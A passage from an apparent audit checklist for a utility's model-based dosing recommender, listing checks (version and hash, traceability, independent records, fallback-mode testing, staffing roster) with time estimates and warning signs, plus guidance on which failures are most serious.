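| Compare the running model's version and hash with the inventory | 30 minutes | There is no version on file |
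| Pick one dose from last month and ask for its inputs, model version and approver | 1 hour | Only the vendor can find them |
| Compare ten results in the laboratory notebook with the historian | 1 hour | There is no separate record to compare |
| Ask for the date and hand samples of the last live switch to the fallback mode, then watch one if conditions allow | 2 hours | Nobody has tried it |
| Write names into a 48-hour manual roster | 30 minutes | The same person appears on two shifts at once |
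| Look for the last exercise's findings in the current plan | 30 minutes | The report lists changes that nobody made |

Ten matching laboratory results don't prove that the historian is clean, but the check quickly finds out whether an independent record exists.

The utility can fix some failures, such as a missing name or model version, the same afternoon, though it should ask why nobody had noticed them. An untested fallback mode is much more serious, because every step that begins with "bypass" depends on it. Until the utility has tested the fallback mode, the reviewer should assume that the works can't safely switch off the recommender.
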